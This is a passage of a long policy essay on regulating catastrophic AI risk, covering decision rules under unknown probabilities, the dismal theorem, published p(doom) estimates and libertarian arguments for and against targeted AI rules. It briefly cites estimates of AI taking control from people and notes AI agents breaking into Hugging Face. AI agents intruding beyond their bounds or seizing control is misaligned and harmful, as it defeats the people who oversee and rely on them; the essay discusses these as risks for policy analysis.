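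Reactor accidents are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Chernobyl left land unusable for decades, and the evacuated families could not get their old lives back. But engineers learned from the accident and modified other reactors of the same design. Irreversibility therefore justifies treating nuclear power as an extreme case if it means permanent damage to one region, but not if it means that a whole society loses the ability to correct its mistake. The regional definition also covers some dams and mines.

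The principle also applies differently to different AI systems. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so a limited trial followed by wider release makes sense. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a much more serious decision, even if nobody has yet misused it. The American state laws define catastrophic risk by the number of victims and the kind of incident, not by whether the model can be recalled. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but that does little once other people have copied the weights.

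## Dangers whose probability is unknown

How long to wait before releasing an AI model, what premium to charge its developer and how much to spend on making it safer all depend on the chance of a disaster. A regulator can estimate how many deaths next year's cigarettes will cause because researchers have followed smokers and non-smokers for decades and counted how many died at each age. She can then multiply that number by the value of a statistical life. She can't do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. A defender of markets might argue that if nobody knows the odds, a different rule is justified.

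### Unknown odds and known ranges

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives several reasons why people may know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. An event may be new or unrepeatable, it may depend on parts of a system that interact unpredictably, or too many factors may influence it. All of these reasons plausibly apply to AI. Regulators of air pollution and food safety, by contrast, face the same kind of case repeatedly.

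Sunstein separates pure uncertainty, where the probability could be almost anything, from bounded uncertainty, where people can give a range. A range is often enough to decide whether to regulate. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, and no one can say how likely each figure in that range is. Even the lowest figure leaves a gain of $50 million, so the regulator should adopt the rule. If the benefit were instead either $50 million or $5 billion, the rule would break even if the higher figure had about a 1 per cent chance, so the regulator would only have to judge whether the true chance was above or below that. By the same reasoning, banning a technology would be a mistake if it costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

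This method fails when both ranges are very wide. Sunstein imagines a technology whose harms run from nothing to $900 billion or even human extinction, and whose benefits run from nothing to $2 trillion. He calls it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely, as some theorists would. The probability of disaster would also depend on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of disaster is one half. Splitting disaster into extinction and something milder raises it to two thirds.

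### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the danger of using this rule everywhere. One option yields 7 or 6 depending on events, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

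The American philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for a special case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. He thought the rule made sense when three conditions held together:

- the chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them;
- she cares very little for what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her;
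- the options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner, an environmental philosopher, turned these conditions into a rule for governments in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Sunstein quotes his main example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B, because a slap is much better than being shot and the extra $50 matters little.

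Knowing the odds could reverse the choice. If the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, a person who valued her life at $9 million would price that risk at 90 cents. Option A would then be better than even a guaranteed $50. Gardiner's principle therefore applies only while she knows too little about the odds.

He added a fourth condition, that the threat be realistic, so that governments need not guard against every disaster someone can describe. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires some judgment of its probability. The condition still seems workable if officials can rule out absurd dangers without being able to rank the rest by probability. It helps much less with AI, where the main dispute is whether a takeover by machines is realistic.

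Economists argued against Rawls that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty, because it assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities and ignores them. But he accepts it for bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a rule of eliminating that risk at any price treats the outcome as certain.

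Minimax regret, like maximin, is a rule that works without probabilities. It compares each outcome with the best result the chooser could have had in the same circumstances, and minimises the largest shortfall. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake, which scientists might save by adding an iron compound, to show how the two rules can disagree. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the iron's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

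| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret favors adding iron, which can cause a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing can cause a regret of 7. Both rules seem cautious, but a regulator who knows no probabilities still has to decide whether to guard against the worst outcome or the worst missed opportunity, and for AI these aims lead to opposite choices.

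### Sunstein's principle and its price

In 2006, Sunstein proposed the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Of its three grounds, only the third, the difference between risk and uncertainty, requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis done properly.

In his 2024 essay he applies that third ground to AI, with more emphasis on the downsides of precautions. Removing the worst case may be very expensive and may forgo large benefits, including the unlikely but wonderful outcomes he calls "miracles". It may also create new dangers whose odds are unknown too. For example, a national ban on advanced AI could move the work to a country with weaker safeguards.

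Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology brings a net gain of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator who follows maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, must ban it. Most people would risk losing $10 million for a chance to gain $2 billion, even without knowing the odds. If the worst case were a million deaths, many of the same people would want the ban.

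A society that applied maximin to every danger of unknown probability might also have nothing left to spend on dangers whose probability is known. Sunstein imagines a society with up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many serious hazards with known probabilities as high as 90 per cent. If removing each danger is expensive, the society could spend everything it has on the first group while hazards in the second, such as soot and cigarettes, went on killing people.

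He nevertheless thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent. If people take too many precautions, "well, so be it". He admits that decision theory can't settle the hardest cases and that someone has to use judgment. This leaves the defender of markets with less of a principle than she wanted. A critic could accept everything in the essay and still judge that AI's benefits are too large to give up.

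### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman (2009) found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the usual method of multiplying losses by probabilities can fail. Under certain assumptions the expected loss is infinite, so no finite sum is too much to pay to avoid it. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

One assumption is that people don't know how widely future living standards might vary and have to estimate this from a limited number of observations. Even if they think outcomes follow a bell curve, they have to average over many possible widths. The widest curves make extreme outcomes much more likely, so the average has a fat tail, which means that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. More data makes the tail thinner but never removes it, because disasters are too rare to supply many observations.

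The other assumption is about how much more people value an extra unit of consumption as they get poorer. Weitzman used a standard formula in which that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With one common setting, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit eight times as valuable and the total loss roughly four times as large.

In both series below, the loss quadruples each time consumption halves again. The chance of reaching the next level halves at each step in one series and falls to a tenth of its previous value in the other.

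| Consumption falls to | Size of loss | Chance halves: expected loss | Chance falls to a tenth: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 | 1 in 100: 0.04 | 1 in 100: 0.04 |
| One quarter | 16 | 1 in 200: 0.08 | 1 in 1,000: 0.016 |
| One eighth | 64 | 1 in 400: 0.16 | 1 in 10,000: 0.0064 |
| One sixteenth | 256 | 1 in 800: 0.32 | 1 in 100,000: 0.00256 |
| All levels, without end | | No limit | About 0.067 |

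When the chance only halves from one row to the next, each row adds twice as much as the one before, even though its disaster is less likely. The total is about 41 after ten rows and keeps growing. An analyst can't ignore the remote possibilities, because they make up nearly all of the total. When the chance falls to a tenth, the amounts shrink quickly and she can stop after a few rows.

Weitzman's tail is fatter than either of these. In his model, the chance might fall in inverse proportion to, say, the fourth power of the number of halvings. It would then drop by about a third between the tenth halving and the eleventh, but by only 4 per cent between the hundredth and the next, while the loss would quadruple with each halving. He measured the danger by how much people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption, and found that this sum is infinite for any finite amount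 of evidence.

Weitzman put a ceiling on the loss, something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. This makes the total finite, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything on climate change. The answer depends heavily on the ceiling, and nobody knows what it should be. He also offered rough odds of 5 per cent that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and 1 per cent that it would warm by more than 20°C, and described them as wildly uncertain. He argued that such uncertainty is a reason to worry more, because on his assumptions it fattens the tail of the probability distribution. Most people's instinct is to ignore a tiny probability until scientists can measure it.

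### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that a fat tail isn't enough for the theorem to hold. People must also dislike risk strongly compared with how fast the chances fall. In his simplified version, each 1 per cent fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth α per cent more, and k measures how quickly the chance of a collapse shrinks as the collapse gets deeper. Expected loss is infinite only if α is greater than 1 + k. In the table, α is 3. When the chance halves at each step, k is 1 and the total is infinite. When it falls to a tenth at each step, k is about 3.3 and the total is finite, though statisticians would still call the tail fat.

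Nordhaus then estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample and 2.4 for the very worst. If k is 3, the theorem would hold only if α were above 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show. OMB's figure for α was 1.4.

His data can't show how likely human extinction is. The worst cases were wars and collapses in single countries, and each left survivors, who often had help from outside.

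Nordhaus's objection to the other assumption, that the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero, is more damaging. If this were true, people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth had a million zeros after the decimal point. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

He also noticed that the theorem describes how bad the future might be, but not how much any policy would improve it. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting what a government should do. Likewise, an unlimited expected loss from AI would not justify a licensing scheme that left the danger unchanged.

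Robert Pindyck generalized the asteroid point in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He thought it made little sense to treat the value of consumption as unlimited. With any ceiling on that value, the expected loss is finite whether the tail is fat or thin, and depending on the ceiling, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He was not arguing for doing nothing about the climate, since a large enough chance of a bad outcome can justify strict policy even when the expected loss is finite.

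Later evidence on the climate is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) shows how to test the theorem on a limited sample by estimating how fat the tail is, and applies the test to three widely used models of climate economics. Two did not support the theorem, and the third did when it gave considerable weight to the distant future. Weitzman (2011), replying in the same symposium as Pindyck, said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to technical matters. His most durable point is the warning that an analyst who leaves out the unlikely end of the range may miss most of the problem.

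### Tiny probabilities again

If the possible loss has a ceiling, expected harm can be calculated in the ordinary way even under the dismal theorem's other assumptions, though the loss may be very large. At $9 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $72,000 trillion. Spending $10 trillion to deflect Nordhaus's asteroid would then be worthwhile if the chance of impact were above one in 7,200. If the chance were one in ten billion, people should pay no more than about $7 million to deflect it.

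This caps the spending but still gives power to anyone who can invent a disaster. Someone could apparently justify spending $72 billion to stop a new battery by claiming, without evidence, that it has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. Phillips-Robins would discount the claim because it is so large, and Gardiner would ask whether the threat was realistic. Both are, in effect, asking for a mechanism by which the battery could end the world.

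Maximin does worse on this point than minimizing expected harm. A regulator who follows it treats a one-in-a-billion danger like a one-in-ten danger when she can't tell which it is. Companies and campaigners would then have a reason to keep the odds obscure. A developer who published a careful estimate of a small risk might face lighter rules than one who published nothing, which would be good, but an opponent of the technology would gain by disputing every estimate.

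### Precautions that are dangerous themselves

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread endorsed a stronger one, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

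In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a dispute over the limit on arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might prevent as few as six deaths. But expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some economists estimated that every $7 million of regulatory cost led to one death, while others put the figure at $50 million. On those estimates, the stricter limit would cause between 4 and nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein did not vouch for any of these numbers, but used them to show that someone who must avoid every possible risk can neither adopt the stricter limit nor reject it.

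A country that closes its nuclear reactors to avoid an accident will probably burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. Applying a strong precautionary principle only to the reactors would increase the harm from coal smoke, and applying it to coal plants as well would leave the country without electricity.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticised a version of the principle that is easy to refute. Most versions cover only severe dangers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the climate case, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon contrasts a "Methane Nightmare", which makes the Earth barely habitable, with the "Unnecessary Expenditure" of a government that prepared for a disaster that never came. Nobody comparing these outcomes would be paralysed, because the worst result of precaution is only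 wasted money. Her argument is harder to apply to AI if stopping its development could also lead to deaths or leave people less able to prevent another catastrophe.

The history of regulation suggests that regulators do not always follow even the weak version of the precautionary principle. Officials long delayed action on asbestos because nobody had conclusively proved the link with lung disease. More recently, the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of cutting fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A regulator who took the Rio wording seriously could not treat uncertainty as a reason to count those benefits as zero. The weak version therefore has real consequences, although Sunstein found it unobjectionable in 2002 and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had dismissed it as trivial by 2005 because everyone already complied with it. Those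 consequences are the same for an ordinary harm such as soot as for AI.

### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. In September 2025 Axios reported that Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking control from people. Soares and Yudkowsky gave no percentage in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A critic who worked out Soares's charge used a much lower figure, 0.38 per cent, from a 2022 tournament of skilled forecasters. Specialists in AI who took part in the tournament gave a median of 3 per cent, and months of argument did little to narrow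 the gap between the two groups.

These figures don't all describe the same event, since things could go very badly, or an AI could take control, without everybody dying. Jones's rough method values a life at $10 million. If the figures all referred to extinction, a person would by this method pay $38,000 to remove a 0.38 per cent risk and $2.5 million, far more than most people will ever have, to remove a 25 per cent risk.

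Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. A car insurer can work from past accidents and a poker player from the rules, but nobody has comparable past events or a precise model for AI. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives this view some support. Respondents asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median probability of 5 per cent. Others, asked about the same result coming from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many of the answers were probably impressions that different wording could change.

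Some economists deny that the probability of an event can ever be unknown. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. A government that spends $1 billion on AI safety and no more has in effect assigned a probability to the danger. Sunstein replies that we could infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors in the same way, but this wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also describes an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. We can't learn how many of the balls are blue from the fact that someone bets on blue.

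Both sides have a point, but their disagreement matters less for policy than it seems to. The regulator has to decide whether to act, and she can work out which probabilities would justify acting. Suppose she accepts that the true figure lies somewhere between 0.38 and 25 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, a measure that removed one hundredth of the danger would be worth about $2.7 trillion to the world, valuing each life at $9 million. If the measure cost a few billion dollars, she could approve it without knowing where in the range the true figure lies. She would still have difficulty finding out whether it would remove even that much of the danger.

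A sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a billion will reject the range, and no calculation can make him accept it. Averaging all the forecasts would not settle the disagreement either. John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote about unknown probabilities, observed that people who distrust their own judgment tend to copy everyone else's. He thought such conventions were liable to collapse just when people knew least about the future.

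### Whether little would be lost

Gardiner's principle applies to AI only if people would lose little by giving up the possible benefits of the dangerous course. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost. Sunstein doubted that even climate policy met it, because expensive energy would cause poverty and unemployment. He thinks eliminating the worst case for AI would sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

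Jones's model of growth and extinction makes the condition more precise. In the model, the risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value for them. People for whom it loses value fastest are close to Rawls's choosers, who already have enough and care little for more. So the condition may hold for a comfortable person in a rich country who sees AI as a source of extra income. It is much less likely to hold for someone without clean water, or for a patient with a disease that AI might help cure.

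One defence is that no gain, however large, could outweigh extinction, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition. But if nothing could outweigh any chance of extinction, the same reasoning would require closing particle accelerators. People also accept small risks of their own deaths for money every day. Another defence comes from *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), which argues that a dislike of risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does. If that is right, the reason for caution is how bad the worst case is, and it would remain even if someone worked out the probability.

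Whether the condition holds also depends on the precaution. Requiring an annual report to a state office takes almost nothing away from AI users, so the condition holds, but no special principle is needed to defend the requirement. Sunstein calls this the objection from triviality, since people should obviously prevent an uncertain catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up whatever such systems could have done for medicine and poverty, so the condition fails unless those hopes are mistaken. The principle is most useful for precautions between these extremes. If a government could stop the few most dangerous kinds of training while people went on using existing models, they might keep most of the benefits, and the unknown odds of catastrophe would then be a fair reason to act. Whether anyone can restrict training that narrowly is a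 technical question on which developers and their critics disagree.

### Which dangers have unknown odds

Smoking is the clearest case where the principle doesn't apply. Fine particles are nearly as clear a case, since researchers can estimate a range for the number of deaths they cause.

Nuclear power was once a danger of unknown probability, but its risks can now be estimated. The philosopher Jon Elster recommended maximin for it in 1983, when there was little experience of serious accidents. Regulators now have decades of operation to study, and Sunstein thinks the example looks badly out of date, as does Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops. Both cases show the risk of basing permanent rules on ignorance, since a danger with unknown odds may turn out to be small or, as with asbestos, large.

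AI fits the principle best of the four, at least for the most capable systems. The fit will get worse as incidents accumulate, and a rule based on missing probabilities should lapse or change once researchers can estimate them. But unknown odds alone don't distinguish AI from ordinary products. Nobody knows the long-term effects of a new sweetener or vape flavour when it first goes on sale, and a defender of markets would not usually ban it. She would want special treatment only where the unknown danger was also enormous, so her principle needs a threshold for the size of the danger, which has to come from one of the others.

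## Whether a defender of markets can accept an exception for catastrophe

A defender of markets can agree that a danger deserves special treatment and still doubt that a government should provide it. She may accept that an AI disaster could be enormous, permanent and more than any firm could pay for, yet expect officials to make it more likely or to abuse their new powers. People who share her distrust of regulation disagree about whether governments should act.

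### Ball's four reasons

Dean Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity". He opposes pauses and bans on AI development and new rules on algorithmic pricing, discrimination and addiction, and he would repeal whole areas of existing law. His one exception is for disasters that people cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or, before long, an attack with a biological weapon.

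He gives four reasons for the exception. First, mass death and destruction are very bad. Second, national defence is one of the main purposes of having a state. Third, firms have little incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. Anthropic, for example, is worth $800 billion, but someone could use one of its models to do $5 trillion of damage. Fourth, the state will step in whether libertarians like it or not, because no security service will ignore software that works as a weapon.

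Ball thinks this last reason may be the most important. He fears officials will try to keep advanced AI for themselves, which would give them unprecedented power and deny everyone else its benefits. Most libertarians who share this fear have responded by playing down the danger of AI, which he thinks gains them a little time at best. He wants them to help write the rules instead, so they can limit what the state may do. He proposes private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies.

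This argument works as long as officials believe in the danger, whether or not a catastrophe is likely. Even a complete sceptic could therefore support modest rules to head off worse ones. But the argument assumes that modest rules will satisfy the officials.

Ball doubts that AI will cause human extinction. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he told Congressman Beyer that researchers had made more progress in getting AI to act as people intend than many of them expected a decade ago. He also argued that no single system is likely to know everything, because useful information will stay scattered. A chip maker, for example, won't let AI agents into its factory without firm guarantees that its data won't reach rivals. But he admits that an engineered disease could wipe out humanity. His argument about information also depends on companies keeping their agents within bounds, and the agents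 that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how difficult that is.

Writing for the Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) also rejects predictions of doom in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. She says there are better answers to people's concerns than shutting down innovation. Ball could agree with both points and still want rules against cyberattacks.

### When slowing things down is the aim

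A libertarian who does fear extinction has made a more radical case. Many libertarians oppose regulation because it makes business and research more expensive, which slows technology and economic growth. If a technology is likely to kill everyone, that slowdown becomes a reason to support regulation. The rules would help even if the government didn't understand AI or chose poor safety tests, as long as they delayed developers while researchers worked on the technical problem.

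A defender of markets can distrust the government equally on ordinary market harms and catastrophic risks, yet still support intervention only for the latter. The objection that governments obstruct whatever they touch won't dissuade her, because she wants the dangerous technology obstructed. But her argument depends on a very high estimate of the danger.

Suppose that government action usually backfires. Nine times out of ten it raises the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points, and one time in ten it lowers the chance by 45 points. Someone who thinks disaster is 95 per cent likely should still support it, because on average it reduces the risk to 93.2 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should oppose it, because even a complete success could remove only 5 points, and on average the action raises the risk to 7.2 per cent.

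The delay also has to be useful. A critic of early pauses pointed out that stopping semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have done almost nothing for AI safety, since researchers had no advanced systems to study. He thought a pause in training large models would be the worst kind of delay, because companies could keep improving their methods and train much larger models as soon as it ended, while safety researchers would have had no new models to test. He was more hopeful about requiring safety tests before release.

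### Rules in principle and bills in practice

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) found it puzzling that writers he admires, including Ball, agree that AI could cause disasters and that governments need targeted rules to prevent them, but oppose each actual bill. Ball had argued against SB 1047, the predecessor of California's SB 53. Kevin Frazier opposed New York's RAISE Act because some of its terms were vague, the attorney general had few resources to enforce it, the fines might be the wrong size and there might not be enough auditors.

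Salib pointed out that these criticisms apply to almost any law, though he did not think they were wrong. Both bills covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and both let companies choose their own precautions. In his view, a critic should reject such a bill only if she can describe a better one and has reason to think legislators will pass it. If the better law would do twice as much good, for example, holding out for it makes sense only if it has more than an even chance of passing.

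That comparison assumes that a flawed law does not make a better one harder to pass. Ball disputes this. He told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices are hard to reverse. He expected that rules based on the computing power used to train a model would become outdated, and preferred to regulate companies based on how much they spend on research.

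Later events support Salib on several points. Ball backed SB 53 in 2025, after new models that reason through problems impressed him. Salib had said that states might copy the first well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and New York rewrote its act, modelling it on California's. He expected no federal safety law soon, and Congress has not passed one.

### Campaigners and the companies they help

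Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published by his venture capital firm a16z, compares AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was harmful. Bootleggers benefited from the same law because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because sincere campaigners supply the moral case and established companies then shape the law to keep out competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after campaigners demanded an end to banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much larger.

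The growth of the banks does not show how large they would have become without the act, or whether the act made another crisis less likely. A better test of whether a rule protects incumbents is who bears its cost. California's law exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties, which spares the start-ups that might challenge the large ones. A licensing requirement would help established companies much more, since a small firm or a group that gives its software away might not be able to afford the approval process. So Andreessen's argument is a reason to prefer disclosure to licensing, but it doesn't show that every rule protects incumbents.

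Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough. His own firm backs AI companies, so a critic could question his motives too. On the merits, he says that a machine isn't alive and so will not decide to kill anyone, and that nobody has stated the prediction of extinction in a form that evidence could refute. He accepts that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, but thinks the answer is to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence.

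His point about machines is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm without wanting anything. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is also sceptical of predictions of doom and doubts that AI agents act of their own volition, but it still warns that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Criminal law also has little effect on an attacker who expects to die, and none on an accident.

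Andreessen's strongest objection is that a real ban on AI would require a world government to monitor every computer, because AI consists of mathematics and code that people can copy freely. That would be true if anyone could build a dangerous system at home. But as Carpenter and Ezell noted, a regulator may be able to watch the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models. The objection will become stronger if training becomes cheap.

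### Ordinary tests for an unusual danger

James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, takes a more moderate line. He would put AI rules through the steps American agencies are already supposed to follow. The regulator shows that a problem exists, defines the result she wants, lists several solutions and ranks them. The list should include doing nothing and repealing existing rules that make the problem worse. The ranking should count new dangers a rule creates, such as the risk that a ban would stop careful developers and leave AI development to criminals and hostile governments.

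The difficulty is in the first step, where Broughel asks for evidence that a problem is severe or systemic, not a few isolated cases. If only past harm counts as evidence, no unprecedented catastrophe can meet this requirement. One could if laboratory tests of what a system can do also count, and one of his own examples suggests that they should. He thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to software that would probably make it easy for people to get methods of making dangerous pathogens. He accepts strict oversight where a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His exception is therefore close to Ball's, but he demands more proof.

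Broughel also argues that governments should start from a presumption in favour of resilience, which he expects markets and growing wealth to provide. He lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He considers resilience a better strategy than prevention in four of them, and thinks either could be better in the other four.

This count proves very little. Resilience wins its four scenarios by definition, because in two the technology is impossible or harmless, and in the other two nothing the government does would work. The table doesn't settle which approach is better in the scenarios people argue about, where the danger is real and a policy could reduce it. Adding more scenarios in which AI is harmless would give resilience more wins without making AI any safer.

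### When the state is the danger

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Defense Department unless the department promised not to use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026), the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain threat. The label would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties with Anthropic, and Anthropic sued.

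The dispute supports Ball's claim that the state will act without being invited, since the Pentagon did not need a law on catastrophic AI risk to act as it did. It is less clear that his private institutions would have helped, because a body that checks whether models are safe could not have stopped the Pentagon from punishing a supplier over a contract.

Reason draws the opposite lesson, that regulation and government control are "dangerous and counterproductive". It argues that developers should train AI models to respect liberty, much as privacy activists built encryption tools because they did not trust governments to keep their promises. The comparison is imperfect because good encryption protects a message even from a government that knows how the encryption works, while a government that controls a model can retrain it.

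Drake Thomas, who commented on the argument for slowing AI down, gave an example in which government intervention makes extinction less likely but the future worse. Without intervention, advanced AI arrives in ten years. There is a 90 per cent chance that it destroys humanity and a 10 per cent chance that its makers control it and things go well. With intervention, it arrives in 20 years and the chance that someone controls it doubles, but if someone does, there is a 75 per cent chance that the result is an authoritarian dystopia.

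| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity destroyed | 90% | 80% |
| Dystopia | None | 15% |
| Good outcome | 10% | 5% |
| Years until advanced AI | 10 | 20 |

A person should oppose this intervention if she thinks the dystopia is as bad as extinction, because the intervention halves the chance of a good outcome. She should support it if she thinks life in the dystopia would be worth more than a third as much as the good outcome. The table also leaves out the benefit that everyone who would have died after ten years gets at least ten more years.

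The example shows why optimists about AI tend to worry more about the state. With these figures, if dystopia is as bad as extinction, intervention improves the chance of a good outcome only if the risk of dystopia, once someone controls the AI, is below 50 per cent. If the danger from AI is instead 10 per cent and intervention halves it, the chance of a good outcome without intervention is 90 per cent, so a risk of dystopia of a little over 5 per cent is enough to make intervention a mistake. Two people who distrust the state equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the danger from AI.

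### Whether a free market could end in central control

In 2026 Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* used the fear of concentrated power to argue against the free market. Classical liberals want governments to leave industry alone because competition makes everyone richer and intervention can lead to tyranny. But some leaders of the AI industry predict that their technology will create a "permanent underclass". According to Compact, many of them also believe they are building an instrument of world government.

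The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton", and suggests that a company or country far enough ahead in AI could establish one. If the AI race leads to one, leaving the companies alone is also a way of remaking the world from the top down. Ball, who describes himself as partly a conservative, says he distrusts such projects, even libertarian ones.

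Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted, much of it without people's consent, but turned out for the better. He admitted that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

His reply answers the charge about world government if he is right that information will stay scattered among competing companies. It is a weaker answer to the charge about an underclass. In his interview with Wiblin, he himself worried that AI might leave many people without a role in the economy and said that a company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem, but his exception for catastrophes covers neither case.

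If AI systems gradually did every job better than people and bought up the world's land and resources through voluntary sales, everyone would be poor, but nobody would have stolen anything. A strict libertarian may therefore have no objection. One proposed remedy is to give every living person a share of all property in advance, so that people could live on the rent. A critic answered that very clever systems would soon talk people into selling their shares. Anyone who wants to prevent this outcome needs an argument about inequality or power, because the scenario involves no catastrophe in the sense of a single disastrous event.

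### Three disagreements

Most of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, whether state action would make it less likely, and whether an exception can stay narrow.

| | Likelihood of a catastrophe | Effect of state action | Keeping the exception narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Misuse is a serious danger, extinction doubtful | Limited rules would help | Possible if people who distrust the state help write the rules |
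| Libertarians who expect extinction | Very high | Would probably help by slowing developers down | Matters much less than survival |
| Andreessen | Misuse is real, extinction a superstition | Enforce existing laws; a ban would need tyranny | Impossible, because controls always grow |
| Broughel | Not yet shown | Each rule must prove its worth | Possible if legislators are specific |

New evidence could reduce disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, and perhaps about state action. Whether an exception stays narrow depends on politics, and some of the best objections to Ball are about this.

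### How an exception grows

If a government may control AI because it harms outsiders, anyone who wants more control has a reason to look for such a harm. One sceptic warned that people who want to restrict a libertarian's freedom need only make up an externality. For example, someone might claim that homosexuality must be illegal because God punishes cities for it with hurricanes.

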